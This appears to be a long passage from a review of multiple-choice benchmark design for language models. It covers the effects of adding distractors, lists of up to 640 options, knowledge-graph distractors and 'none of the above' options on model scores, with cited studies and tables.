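The first reviewer recorded both the key and a borrowed option as defensible answers in 43 questions, and the second reviewer did so in 15. Half of the sampled questions had negative stems, so Bayram weighted the counts to match the full benchmark. The weighted shares are 15.6% and 6.3%, and the lower figure would rise to 14.3% if all the unresolved questions had the same fault. If GPT-6 Astra chose the borrowed answer half the time on such questions, it would lose roughly 3 to 8 points. Extra correct answers could account for much of the 10.6-point fall, but probably not all of it.

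These shares are rough because the audit has serious weaknesses, which Bayram documents. The corrections to the second reviewer's answers drew on the first reviewer's, so the two sets are no longer independent. A script had filled in the second reviewer's 1,000 verdicts on individual borrowed options, all of which rated the option a valid and plausible distractor. Bayram's counts don't use those verdicts. The returned files also included a script for querying a language model, and Bayram could not establish whether either reviewer had used AI. One correction was explicitly based on the recorded key, although the reviewers were supposed to judge each question before seeing the key.

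Bayram concludes that the lower scores are not evidence of a better test, and does not propose the benchmark for ranking models.

### How many options human tests need

Research on tests for people gives little reason to use ten options. The standard source, Michael Rodriguez's 2005 meta-analysis of 80 years of research, recommends three options per question. Rodriguez argues that further options are typically implausible and do little to improve a test's statistical quality, in a passage reproduced in Ohio State University's *How Many Options Should a Multiple-choice Question Have?* (2018). Three-option questions also take less time to write and answer, so an exam can cover more material.

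There is also a mathematical argument for three options. *A Method for Converting 4-Option Multiple-Choice Items to 3-Option Multiple-Choice Items* (Wolkowitz, Foley and Zurn, 2023) cites a 1964 result by Amos Tversky that the optimal number is 2.718 under certain conditions. The main condition is that the total number of options on the test is fixed. If examinees have time to read 60 options, the test can have 20 questions with three options, 15 with four, or 6 with ten. More possible answer patterns allow finer distinctions between examinees. With k options per question there are k^(60/k) patterns, which is about 3.5 billion for three options, 1.1 billion for four and 1 million for ten.

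Language models don't take exams with a fixed time limit, so this argument matters much less for benchmarks. But plausible wrong answers are still hard to find.

Experiments with people mostly show small effects. Al-lawama and Kumwenda (2023), in *Decreasing the options’ number in multiple choice questions*, randomly assigned final-year medical students to questions with three or five options. Students with three options finished in 32 minutes on average, compared with 45 for those with five. They answered 75% correctly, compared with 73%, and the reliability of the two tests did not differ significantly.

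An extra option sometimes helps. *A generative AI-driven interactive listening assessment task* reports that, across 150 listening questions, adding a fifth option lowered average accuracy from 57% to 54%. The know-or-guess formula predicts 54.1%, so fewer lucky guesses could account for the whole drop. The questions also became slightly better at separating strong test takers from weak ones, and the median response took only two seconds longer.

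There is less evidence on longer lists of options. Guo, Zu and Kyllonen (2018), in *A Simulation‐Based Method for Finding the Optimal Number of Options*, started from an existing test with eight options per question and simulated removing the options that worked badly. They estimated that the best number for that test was about five.

The number of options need not be the same for every question. *Fixed or mixed* compared three versions of a test from a training programme in fetal monitoring. The version with mixed numbers of options had a reliability of 0.82, against 0.78 with three options throughout and 0.79 with four. The advantage is small, but it suggests that examiners can stop adding options when they run out of plausible distractors without making the test less reliable.

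This research generally assumes that the distractors are wrong. Wolkowitz and colleagues warn that the usual tests for useless distractors depend on this assumption, which does not always hold. If an examiner judges distractors only by how many people choose them, a second correct answer looks like an excellent distractor. By that standard, the borrowed options that lowered GPT-6 Astra's score the most would be the best ones.

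### Distractors from a knowledge graph

Yang, Deng and colleagues (2025) tried to make distractors harder without adding options. In *Enhancing Clinical Multiple-Choice Questions Benchmarks with Knowledge Graph Guided Distractor Generation*, they replaced the distractors in six medical benchmarks and kept the stems and keys. They used PrimeKG, a knowledge graph with about 4 million relationships between diseases, drugs, symptoms and other medical entities.

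A language model first picks out the medical entities in the stem and the key, and the method matches them to points in the graph. A search then follows the graph's links from each entity in the stem. At each step, it discards any entity that belongs to the key and keeps those closest in meaning to the stem and key together. DeepSeek V3, an open language model, draws on the resulting paths to write distractors that should be clearly wrong but tempting to a clinician, with a reason for each.

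DeepSeek V3's own average accuracy fell from 67.0% with the original distractors to 56.9% with the graph-based ones. With distractors it wrote without the graph, its accuracy was 59.0%. The other five models also lost 10 to 12 points with the graph-based distractors. The new distractors replace the old ones, so the chance rate should stay the same, and fewer lucky guesses cannot explain the drop.

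The method made MedXpert, the hardest of the six benchmarks, easier. All six models scored higher with the new distractors than with the originals, and DeepSeek V3's score rose from 21.7% to 30.1%. Yang and colleagues suggest that the language model may not understand such complex material well enough to write better distractors.

The method may also well produce second correct answers, because the search excludes only the recorded answer and stays close in meaning to the stem and key. If two drugs suit a patient and one is the recorded answer, the search can return the other as a wrong option. The prompt forbids any option that someone could interpret as even partly correct, but Yang and colleagues report no expert review of the resulting options. Some of the 10-point drop could therefore come from second correct answers, as in Turkish MMLU Pro.

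### What to check before adding options

Someone who knows the subject has to judge every new option against its new stem, preferably before seeing the key. MMLU-Pro's expert review showed that many added options can turn out to be correct. Asking whether each option is defensible is safer than asking only for the best answer. For negative stems, this means checking that every added distractor belongs to the category in question. Bayram warns that a keyword filter can't replace this check, since it would miss some faulty questions and discard sound ones.

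When five verified wrong answers aren't available, Bayram recommends adding fewer or dropping the question.

Test results can reveal mistakes that the reviewers missed. If strong models or human experts choose a new option more often than weak ones do, it may be correct, and a subject expert should look at it again. Having a group of experts take both versions would also help, because people who know the material should lose few points when all the added options are wrong.

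A test can separate the effect of extra options from that of reordering by keeping the original five in positions A to E and adding the new ones as F to J. Bayram has planned this run and two others but has not carried out any of them. One of the others mixes in the new options while keeping the old ones in order, and the other shuffles all the options repeatedly. Any correction to the answer keys or options would also create a new version of the benchmark, and the models would have to be run on it again.

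## A hundred options and more

A test taker who knows 60% of the answers and guesses blindly on the rest gains 4 points from guessing among ten options, 0.4 points among a hundred and less than 0.1 among 640. Going beyond ten options therefore can't reduce the gain from guessing by much, but two studies from 2026 found that it lowers scores a great deal.

### One misspelt sentence among a hundred

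Lee and Son (2026), in *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options*, gave five models lists of Korean sentences. Exactly one sentence in each list contained a spelling or spacing error, and the model had to give its number. The sentences came from the National Institute of Korean Language, and Lee and Son added the errors. They ran every sentence through three spell checkers, and a sentence could be a distractor only if none flagged it and a target only if all three did. They also removed sentences with constructions that can acceptably be written in two ways in Korean. These rules guard against second correct answers, which made many questions in Turkish MMLU Pro faulty.

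Lee and Son used the same 30 targets throughout. For each target at each list length (4, 10, 20, 50 and 100), they ran 1,000 trials, each with newly sampled distractors in a new random order. The distractors came either from an easy pool of short, simple sentences or from a full pool that also included longer sentences with more clauses and more constructions that writers often get wrong.

| Model | Easy pool, 4 options | Easy pool, 100 | Full pool, 4 | Full pool, 10 | Full pool, 100 | Full pool, 100, if distractors are equally tempting |
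|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100.0% | 99.0% | 98.8% | 96.5% | 85.7% | 71.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.5% | 98.1% | 97.3% | 95.3% | 71.7% | 52.2% |
| A.X 4.0 | 97.7% | 95.1% | 89.0% | 79.8% | 56.6% | 19.7% |
| HyperCLOVA X Think | 98.9% | 80.0% | 92.6% | 81.3% | 21.2% | 27.4% |
| EXAONE 4.0 | 99.8% | 71.4% | 81.2% | 64.1% | 14.0% | 11.6% |

In the full pool, Naver's HyperCLOVA X Think lost 71 points when the number of options rose from four to a hundred, and LG's EXAONE 4.0 lost 67. With four options, both had nearly perfect scores in the easy pool, but EXAONE scored only 81% in the full pool. Google's Gemini 3 Pro lost the least, 13 points (16 according to another table in the same paper). The know-or-guess formula predicts losses of only 0.4 to 6 points for the five models, so nearly all of the decline has some other cause.

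The table's last column gives a better standard of comparison, based on a simple model that *Rigel-Ladon* (Khan, Tiwari and Kumar R, 2026) takes as its starting point. If all distractors are equally tempting, the odds of picking the key (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) are inversely proportional to the number of distractors. HyperCLOVA X Think's odds against three distractors were about 12.5 to 1. A list of a hundred options has 33 times as many distractors, which reduces the odds to 0.38 to 1, or a score of 27%. The actual score was 21%. A model can therefore score 93% with four options and close to 20% with a hundred without getting much worse at telling any one distractor from the key.

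The two Gemini models and A.X 4.0, from SK Telecom, did much better than this calculation predicts, probably because only a few distractors confuse a model, and once those are in the list, adding easier ones makes it little harder. Khan and colleagues found the same pattern when they raised the number of options from 2 to as many as 35 on identical items. Accuracy fell more slowly than it would if every distractor were equally tempting, and the single most tempting distractor predicted errors better than the number of tempting ones. They tested a small classifier that sorted synthetic messages, so the exact rate of decline may not carry over to large language models.

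EXAONE's result in the easy pool is harder to explain by equal competition, which predicts 95% with a hundred options. EXAONE scored 71%, so the long list seems to have caused an additional problem, possibly a tendency to choose early options. In the full pool, HyperCLOVA X Think chose one of the first 20 sentences about 70% of the time and EXAONE about 60%.

The shuffling was also less even than intended. Gemini 3 Pro was right in 99% of the easy-pool trials with a hundred options, yet it chose one of the first 20 sentences in only 12% of them, so the target can't have been among those sentences in the expected 20% of trials. As a result, a model that tends to choose early options loses more points than it should. The test also used only 30 targets, and running a thousand trials on each doesn't make up for that. With a hundred options, the 95% interval across targets for HyperCLOVA X Think's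 guess-adjusted score runs from 11% to 30%.

### Separating the choice from the length of the prompt

A hundred sentences also make a long prompt. In the full pool, the average prompt grew from 285 tokens (the word fragments that models read) with four options to 3,084 with a hundred. To test whether length alone was the problem, Lee and Son added irrelevant text before or after the question: Korean prose about astronomy, an English version of it, rows of symbols, or a list of meaningless Korean entries. The padding lengthened even the four-option prompts to between 1,900 and 2,900 tokens.

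Padding changed the results little for most models. With a hundred options from the full pool, no type of padding lowered either Gemini model's accuracy by more than 0.2 points, and A.X 4.0 lost at most 4.7. But English padding, in the worse of its two placements, lowered HyperCLOVA X Think's accuracy by 17 points in the full pool and 48 in the easy pool. The meaningless Korean list, which was nearly as long, lowered it by only 2 points in the easy pool, so the English text, rather than the length, seems to have caused the drop. Overall, the experiment supports Lee and Son's view that models struggle mainly with choosing among many similar sentences.

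### Lists of up to 640 candidates

*Overwhelmed by Choice* (Lin, Seth and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the same decline appears in other subjects. Its six tasks included finding the passage that answers a search query, choosing a diagnosis from hospital records (the MIMIC dataset), assigning papers and products to categories, and answering MMLU-Pro questions. Each task used 200 items, and open models chose from lists of 5 to 160 options. Accuracy fell in every task as the lists grew.

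A larger run used 1,000 items from HotpotQA, where the model must find a passage for a question that combines several facts. When the number of options rose from 5 to 160, Phi-4-mini's score dropped from 88.0% to 28.7%, Llama-3.1-8B's from 95.3% to 62.2%, and Qwen3-30B's from 99.3% to only 91.2%.

On MIMIC, the researchers extended the lists to 640 options and added OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Its accuracy was 98.5% with 5 options, 77.5% with 160, 68.0% with 320 and 49.0% with 640. The three open models ended between 0 and 9%. The chance rate is already 0.6% with 160 options, so less successful guessing explains almost none of GPT-5.4's 28.5-point drop from 160 to 640. A simple model of equal competition predicts 29% accuracy with 640 options, so GPT-5.4's decline, though large, was slower than predicted.

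Lin and colleagues also measured the margin by which the models preferred the correct option. They took the log-probability a model assigned to the correct option's number and subtracted the highest log-probability it assigned to any distractor's number, so a negative margin means that a distractor scored higher than the correct option. The margin shrank as the lists grew. On HotpotQA, after adjustment for answer length, it fell from 1.97 to 0.80 for Qwen3-30B, from 0.57 to −0.10 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.75 to −0.45 for Phi-4-mini.

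The researchers attribute the shrinking margin mainly to falling confidence in the key, because its score dropped sharply while the distractors' scores stayed about level. That explanation is doubtful because the options' probabilities can't total more than 1, so adding 155 options takes probability away from the key even if its appeal to the model is unchanged. The same effect can hide a rise in the strongest distractor's appeal. In one model, the key's probability halved from 0.88 to 0.44 while the strongest distractor's doubled from 0.11 to 0.22. The smaller margin is sound evidence of closer competition between the key and the distractor, since the shared effect cancels out in the subtraction, but it doesn't show which of the two changed.

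The order of the options mattered here too. With 160 options on MIMIC, Llama-3.1-8B picked from the first fifth of the list 81% of the time, although the correct answers were spread evenly. It still tended to pick early options when the researchers numbered the list backwards, so it wasn't just picking low numbers. The researchers also inserted the correct answer at different points in a list where the model already tended to pick a particular distractor. The later the correct answer appeared, the less often the model switched to it.

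Four reasoning strategies failed to stop accuracy from falling as the lists grew, though some raised it: writing out a chain of thought, criticising a first answer, studying worked examples, and comparing the options in pairs. Lin and colleagues ran this comparison on two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B, so the results don't show whether a strong reasoning model could check 160 options one by one.

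Splitting the list into small groups worked better. The model chose a winner from each group, and the winners went on to the next round. With 160 options on HotpotQA, this raised Llama-3.1-8B's score from 57.5% to 71.0%, but took 42 model calls per question instead of one. Another method collected the model's choices from several shuffled lists and had it choose among them. The paper gives 76.5% for this method in one place, but an average of 54.4% over five repetitions in another, which would be worse than asking once.

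Lin and colleagues' test of prompt length is weaker than Lee and Son's because it added too little text. They padded prompts with up to 7,520 tokens of irrelevant text, but prompts with 160 options are about twice that long, at 14,000 to 19,000 tokens on the two tasks tested, HotpotQA and MIMIC. On HotpotQA, the padding made little difference to two of three models and improved the third. On MIMIC, it lowered scores by 2.5 to 6.5 points on average.

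### Small changes in the number of options

Smaller increases often matter much less, especially when a model can work out the answer before looking for a match among the options. Song, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways Questions Are Asked?*, compared 5 options with 11 on 300 arithmetic word problems from GSM8K and 300 deduction problems from bAbI. They reasoned that the number of options should not affect a model that does the calculation, but that a model that guesses or tries the options in turn should do worse with 11.

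When one of the listed numbers was always correct, GPT-4o fitted the first description on GSM8K, scoring 0.3 points higher with 11 options than with 5. Llama 3 8B lost 3 points, which was not statistically significant, but GPT-3.5 lost 12 and Gemma 7B lost 22. The researchers checked the written reasoning by hand and found that the share of problems with fully correct reasoning fell by only 1.7 points for GPT-3.5 and 5 for Gemma, so most of the loss came when the models chose an option. On the bAbI problems, GPT-4o lost 3 points and Gemma lost 26.

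The distractors may explain why the choice itself became harder. Some were only 5% away from the correct number, and the 11-option version had three of these instead of one. A model with a slightly wrong result can still answer correctly by picking the nearest option, unless a distractor is closer to its result. A wrong result is also more likely to appear on a longer list, so the model is less likely to notice its error.

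*Instruction Boundary* (Ling, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on MMLU-Pro questions that kept between one and nine of the wrong options. Most of the models lost only a little accuracy as the number of options grew, but GPT-3.5 lost more. Ling and colleagues conclude that extra options no longer easily mislead newer models. Some decline is inevitable, however, because lucky guesses become rarer as the list grows. In MMMU-Pro, by contrast, the average loss was about 12 points.

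The choice of options to add or remove probably accounts for some of these differences. Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, a study of how models learn from multiple-choice questions, write the probability of picking the key after faulty reasoning as

(1 − λ)s + λ/n

Here n is the number of options, λ is the weight of blind guessing, and s is how often the model picks the key for some other reason, such as weak distractors. Adding any option reduces the second term, but the first term falls only if the new option is tempting.

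Two small experiments fit the know-or-guess formula. *MORABLES* (2025), a benchmark on the morals of fables, cut eight options to five by removing distractors that the model had not chosen before. Llama 3.3 70B rose from 63.1% to 63.9% and GPT-4o from 71.7% to 73.1%. Both gains were smaller than the 3.2 and 2.4 points that the formula predicts. *SinhalaMMLU* (2025), which uses Sri Lankan exam questions, removed one of the four wrong options at random, and every model improved.

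A longer list can also change how much a model reasons. In Bayram's comparison, GPT-6 Astra reported reasoning on 30% of the questions with five options and on 48% of the same questions with ten.

### What a very long list measures

In Lee and Son's task, a model cannot work out the answer before reading the options, because the question is "Which sentence contains an error?" Each added option is another sentence to check for spelling errors, so answering a hundred-option item is like proofreading a page. The item still measures knowledge of Korean spelling, but it also measures the ability to keep track of a hundred sentences at once.

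Adding options can reverse a ranking. With four options from the full pool, HyperCLOVA X Think beat A.X 4.0 by 93% to 89%, but with a hundred it lost by 21% to 57%. This leaves it unclear which model knows Korean spelling better. Having each model judge every sentence separately would help to settle this, because it would still test spelling but without the list of options.

Lin and colleagues' results give a more direct reason for doubt. Splitting the list recovered 13.5 points without adding any knowledge about the questions, so at least part of the loss comes from the difficulty of handling a long list.

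Very long lists separate models that score almost the same on short ones. Gemini 3 Pro led Gemini 2.5 Flash by 1.5 points with four options drawn from the full pool and by 14 points with a hundred. That gap is worth measuring for tasks that involve long lists in practice, such as assigning medical codes or choosing among hundreds of software tools. On a test of knowledge, it may reflect the wrong ability. Going from ten options to a hundred reduces the score from lucky guesses by at most 9 points, the reduction for a test taker who knows nothing, and someone must check 90 more distractors per question. Spell checkers could check them for Korean sentences, but law and medicine have no equivalent tool.

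## Adding "none of the above" to the options

*WiCkeD* (Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe, 2025) makes benchmarks harder without adding new distractors that need checking. A program replaces one option at random with "none of the above", which becomes the right answer if the program removed the correct option. Picking the most plausible option therefore sometimes fails, because the correct answer may no longer be listed.

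The wording of this option varies between experiments. Raman and colleagues shuffled their options, which makes "above" meaningless, so they wrote "No other option is correct". Whatever the wording, scores depend heavily on how often this option is the correct answer.

### The chance rate stays the same

"None of the above" replaces an option instead of adding one, so a test taker who guesses evenly among k options still gets 1/k of the items right. Guessers who favour or avoid the phrase can do better or worse. The table gives their expected scores on a four-option test.

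| The phrase is the key in | Even guessing | Always picking the phrase | Never picking the phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| no items (it always replaces a distractor) | 25% | 0% | 33% |
| a quarter of the items | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| half of the items | 25% | 50% | 17% |
| every item | 25% | 100% | 0% |

Suppose the phrase is the key in a share q of the items. A guesser who picks it with probability x, and otherwise guesses evenly among the remaining options, has an expected score of

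xq + (1 − x)(1 − q)/(k − 1)

If q = 1/k, this equals 1/k for every value of x, so guessers gain nothing by favoring or avoiding the phrase. Raman and colleagues' design has this advantage because the phrase replaces the key in 1/k of the items and a random distractor in the others. Elhady and colleagues replace a random option, which produces the same share on average.

The choices-only results of Raman and colleagues show why it matters how often "none of the above" is the correct answer. With the question hidden, reasoning models chose it 55.8% of the time and other models 30.1%, although it was correct only 25% of the time. In their written reasoning, the reasoning models often treated the item as a trick question and "none of the above" as the usual answer to one. This habit gained them nothing because the option was correct in only a quarter of the items. If it had always been correct,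 they would have scored 55.8% without seeing the questions. Adding the option also made the choices less revealing, and the reasoning models' lead over the others in the choices-only test shrank from 12.6 points to 5.3.

Under the know-or-guess formula, the balanced design doesn't change the expected score. A test taker who knows an answer either finds it in the list or notices that it is missing, and one who doesn't still has a 1/k chance of guessing correctly. Elimination becomes slightly less useful. The test taker who knows 60% of the answers and can rule out two of the four options on the rest scores about 77% instead of 80%, and any larger drop needs another explanation.

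### How far scores fall

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested whether Anthropic's models judged each option on its own or only compared the options. They replaced the last option of each question with "none of the above", which was therefore correct only when the option it replaced had been correct. Accuracy on MMLU fell sharply, and even the largest model, with 52 billion parameters, chose "none of the above" too rarely. Giving it 20 worked examples instead of five didn't help.

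Elhady and colleagues tested 18 open models on six benchmarks, with five random versions of each. Average accuracy dropped from 70.8% to 58.5%. Qwen2.5-7B lost the most, 19.7 points, while a Qwen model of the same size that DeepSeek had trained to reason lost only 7.3. Qwen2.5-7B also fell further behind the much larger Llama-3.1-70B, from 2 points to 12.

If a model scores 71% on four-option items and never chooses "none of the above" once it is added, it loses at most a quarter of its correct answers, or about 18 points. On benchmarks with more options it loses less, because the phrase is the correct answer less often. The average drop of 12 points is therefore large enough to suggest that many models rarely chose the phrase, even though they first saw five worked examples, usually including at least one where it was correct.

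Having models write out their reasoning (chain-of-thought) reduced the loss for some but not for others. On three versions of MMLU, 14 models lost an average of 5.6 points when they answered directly and 5.2 with chain-of-thought. With chain-of-thought, six models trained to follow instructions lost 3.3 points on average, while the untuned versions of the same models lost 8.2.

In *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025) selected MMLU questions they considered suitable and gave them to 28 models in three forms: unchanged, with "none of the above" replacing a wrong option, and with "none of the above" replacing the correct answer. The last column of the table combines the results for the two altered forms, weighted to match the balanced design, in which "none of the above" is correct for a quarter of the items.

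| Model | Original | Phrase replaces a distractor | Phrase replaces the key | Balanced design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 93.4% | 86.2% | 59.2% | 79.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90.8% | 85.2% | 65.7% | 80.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 88.0% | 82.1% | 38.4% | 71.2% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 83.9% | 77.2% | 44.5% | 69.0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 80.2% | 76.0% | 20.6% | 62.2% |
| Average of all 28 models | 73.8% | 67.4% | 35.0% | 59.3% |

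The same models lose an average of 6, 39 or about 15 points on the same questions, depending on how often "none of the above" is correct. The loss of about 15 points, in the balanced form, is close to the 12 points that Elhady and colleagues report. How often the phrase is correct can also affect rankings. Claude 3.5 Haiku scores higher than Gemma 2 27B in the original and balanced forms but lower when the phrase is always correct.

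The 6-point loss occurred even though the correct answer was still in the list. A model that ignored "none of the above" would have had only three options to consider, which should have helped it if anything. Most of the loss presumably comes from models choosing "none of the above" when it was wrong, so they didn't simply avoid it.

### Choosing the least incorrect option

One explanation for these losses is that models compare the options without deciding whether any of them is correct. Wang, Zhao and colleagues proposed this in *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024), after an experiment with "none of the above". To exclude lucky guesses as far as possible, they kept only the knowledge questions that each model had answered correctly in every order of the options. They then replaced the correct option in each question with "none of the above".

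Llama 3 70B had previously answered all of these MMLU questions correctly, but it now chose "none of the above" on only 22.6% of them, less often than if it had guessed at random. GPT-4o chose it on 60.3%. Adding worked examples in which "none of the above" was correct raised GPT-4o's rate to 68.6% but lowered Llama 2 13B's from 17.2% to 6.7%.

Reluctance to choose the phrase "none of the above" could also produce this result, so Wang, Zhao and colleagues ran a version without it. They replaced the correct option with a meaningless string and told the model that it could respond "no answer" if nothing in the list was correct. GPT-4o did this on 59.5% of the MMLU questions and GPT-4o mini on 32.8%. GPT-4o mini had chosen "none of the above" on 50.6%, and both GPT-4o mini figures come from prompts with worked examples. Scores fell without the phrase, which suggests that reluctance to choose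 it wasn't the main problem. The comparison isn't perfect, because models may also have a habit of choosing from the list.

The least-incorrect hypothesis also fits the models' judgments when they saw each option separately. GPT-4o accepted 27% of the MMLU distractors as correct. Among the options that the open models accepted, their confidence in the most convincing distractor was 84 to 99% of that in the correct answer.

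If a model has only picked the best of four options, its choice is weak evidence that it would recognise the other three as wrong, or that it would have given the right answer without seeing the options. Comparing options isn't a fault in itself, since ordinary multiple-choice questions require it. People do it too, and Tam and colleagues point to research on police line-ups, in which witnesses tend to identify somebody even when the culprit is absent.

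### Credit for wrong answers

When "none of the above" is the correct option, a test taker can earn the point without knowing the actual answer, either by ruling out every other option or by working out a wrong answer that isn't listed. For example, a doctor might be sure that none of three listed diagnoses fits a patient but have no idea what the right diagnosis is.

Song and colleagues measured how often models were right for the wrong reason. Each problem had five options, the last of which was "Something else". This option was never correct in one version of the problems and always correct in another. The table compares the models' choices with their hand-checked reasoning.

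| Model and task | Correct choice, phrase never the key | Correct reasoning | Correct choice, phrase always the key | Correct reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, arithmetic | 91.3% | 93.7% | 97.7% | 92.7% |
| GPT-4o, deduction | 80.0% | 81.7% | 83.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5, arithmetic | 83.7% | 80.7% | 16.7% | 80.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, arithmetic | 77.3% | 81.0% | 19.0% | 76.7% |
| Gemma 7B, arithmetic | 67.3% | 60.7% | 2.0% | 54.0% |

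On the deduction problems, GPT-4o's score rose slightly when "Something else" was always the correct option, while the share of responses with fully correct reasoning halved. At least half of its correct choices therefore came with faulty reasoning. When a model reaches a wrong conclusion that isn't listed, "Something else" is the natural choice, and here it was always right.

The balanced design largely solves this problem. A test taker who always reaches a wrong answer that isn't listed, and so always picks "none of the above", scores 100% if that option is always the key, but only 1/k if it is the key in 1/k of the items. The balanced design doesn't help with test takers who can reject every distractor without knowing the answer, but they would also find the key in an ordinary item.

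### Questions that depend on the removed answer

Removing the key can also make a question ambiguous. Tam and colleagues describe an item that asks what to call an unborn vertebrate that has developed the basic structure of its kind. The key is "a fetus", and one distractor is "an embryo". Without "a fetus", a knowledgeable test taker might well choose "an embryo", the preceding stage, instead of "none of the above". The problem is greatest in questions that ask for the best answer, because once the key is removed, another option becomes the best one left.

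Elhady and colleagues leave a question unchanged if it has a single best answer rather than a single correct one. To identify these questions, they had GPT-4o mini label 4,000 questions from four benchmarks as one type or the other, and trained a small classifier on the labels. They labelled a quarter of the questions by hand to test the classifier, which found 98.9% of the best-answer questions. It marked about 20% of the questions in the MMLU family as best-answer questions and less than 5% in the other benchmarks.

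Other researchers exclude many more questions. Tam and colleagues required a question to have one exact answer and no natural progression among its options, and used GPT-4o to apply these rules. On average, 73% of questions passed in science and mathematics subjects, but only 50% in the social sciences. *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bedi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) replaced the correct option in 100 medical exam questions, and a clinician confirmed the replacement as correct in only 68 of them.

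If Tam and colleagues' stricter rules are right, about a fifth of MMLU's questions are unsuitable but still altered in WiCkeD. The program would remove the correct answer from a quarter of those, leaving roughly 5% of all questions with "none of the above" marked correct even though a listed option is arguably better. This could explain part of the drop in scores. But the stricter labels are also uncertain. Tam and colleagues report 72.4% agreement between GPT-4o and humans on 200 questions and a Cohen's kappa of 0.82. These figures can't both be right, because kappa corrects for chance agreement and so can't exceed raw agreement.

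Ambiguous questions might also explain some of the differences between subjects. When "none of the above" replaced the correct answer, Tam and colleagues found a drop of 66% in business ethics and 18% in college mathematics, although their abstract gives 48.1% for business ethics and 14.6% for mathematical reasoning. They suggest that a model calculates the answer to a mathematics problem first and then finds that it is not among the options, whereas in business ethics it has to compare the options. That is plausible, but the ethics questions may also be more likely to have another defensible answer once the correct one is removed.

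### The debate over tests for people

Test designers have argued for decades about whether to use "none of the above". Critics mainly object that students with gaps in their knowledge can still get the item right by elimination. Tam and colleagues trace this concern to studies by Frary in 1991 and Gross in 1994. They also report that, in a 2014 experiment by DiBattista and colleagues, students' average score dropped from 61.4% to 41.8% when "none of the above" was the correct answer. So students lose points too, though they and the language models answered different questions.

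The option may also put off students who know the answer. Elhady and colleagues cite research suggesting that it can lower test takers' confidence and lead them to avoid it even when it is correct. A study cited by Tam and colleagues found that such questions can impair learning even when students receive feedback, because they have studied a list of wrong answers. The harm to learning is a serious objection in a classroom but doesn't matter for a benchmark, because the model doesn't learn from the test.

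The option also has defenders, including García-Pérez, who wrote a 1993 article titled "In defence of 'none of the above'." According to Tam and colleagues, defenders argue that the option can make measurement more accurate when it is a wrong answer. Tam and colleagues also cite a 1990 study by Rich and Johanson, in which "none of the above" was the correct answer in half of the items that contained it. Those items had a reliability of 0.865, compared with 0.828 for ordinary items, and separated strong students from weak ones about equally well, with discrimination indices of 0.581 and 0.584.

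The discrimination index is the share of high scorers who get an item right minus the share of low scorers who do. KR-20, a reliability coefficient, measures how consistently a test's items rank the same people. Tam and colleagues calculated both for language models, using the top and bottom 27% as the high and low scorers. When "none of the above" replaced the correct option, average discrimination rose in every group of subjects, for example from 0.374 to 0.469 in science and mathematics. Reliability stayed at 0.93 or higher.

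Both measures compare performance on an item with performance on the rest of the same test, so they can't show what the test measures. If some models consistently choose "none of the above" and others consistently avoid it, a test in which it is always correct will separate them very reliably, even if they know the same amount. Many of the original questions were also too easy to distinguish between models, so almost any change that made them harder could improve discrimination.

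### Memorisation, weak reasoning or reluctance

*None of the Others* (Salido, Gonzalo and Marco, 2025) presents this kind of option as a general technique for distinguishing reasoning from memorisation. Bedi and colleagues used it for a similar purpose, giving six models the 68 clinician-approved medical questions, first in their original form and then with "None of the other answers" as the correct answer. They argued that a model that reasons through a case should do equally well on both versions, because the clinical reasoning hasn't changed.

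All six models scored lower. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 92.6% to 83.8% and o3-mini from 95.6% to 79.4%. Llama 3.3 70B fell the most, from 80.9% to 42.6%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o lost between 26 and 37 points, though the paper's text and table differ on which model had which drop.

Bedi and colleagues conclude that the models rely on familiar patterns, but the models may instead have been reluctant to choose "none of the above". Their experiment can't distinguish the two explanations because that option was always correct, so a program that always picked it would have scored 100%. The two reasoning models may have lost less accuracy because they worked through the cases better, or because they shared a tendency that Raman and colleagues found in other reasoning models, which chose the option more than half the time when they weren't shown the stem.

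Song and colleagues' results are the clearest evidence that reluctance plays a part. GPT-3.5 reasoned correctly on 80% of the arithmetic problems in which "Something else" was the correct answer, but chose it on only 16.7%. Models often chose the number closest to their own result instead, and Gemma and Llama sometimes recalculated repeatedly to get a listed number. Ignorance and weak arithmetic can't explain the gap between GPT-3.5's reasoning and its choices. Neither can memorised options, because the source problems had no options until Song and colleagues added them for the experiment.

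The wording of the option also affected how readily models chose it. When Song and colleagues replaced "Something else" with "None of the above", GPT-3.5's score on the same problems rose from 16.7% to 32.3%, but with 11 options it rose only from 11.3% to 12.0%. Tam and colleagues found that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was correct 32% of the time with "None of the above" and 13% with "Answer not found". The medical or mathematical content was the same for each wording, so a drop in score measured with only one wording partly reflects the choice of words.

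Training can make a model more willing to choose "none of the above" without making it much more accurate overall. Tam and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on MMLU questions in which the phrase was the correct answer, a wrong option, or absent. In the more successful version, which trained on pairs of correct and incorrect responses, accuracy rose from 28.5% to 57.7% when the phrase was correct but fell from 64.1% to 54.7% when it was wrong. Accuracy rises by about 10 points if both cases count equally, but only from 55.2% to 55.5% in the balanced design, where the phrase is correct in a quarter of the items.

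To separate a model's willingness to choose "none of the above" from its judgement of when to choose it, an experimenter therefore needs to record how often the model chooses the phrase when it is the correct answer and when it isn't. Raman and colleagues did this after letting models reason about the question before seeing the options. When DeepSeek-R1 70B chose the phrase, it was right 85% of the time (precision), and it chose the phrase in 58% of the cases where that was the correct answer (recall). It therefore used the phrase selectively but still missed many cases where it applied.

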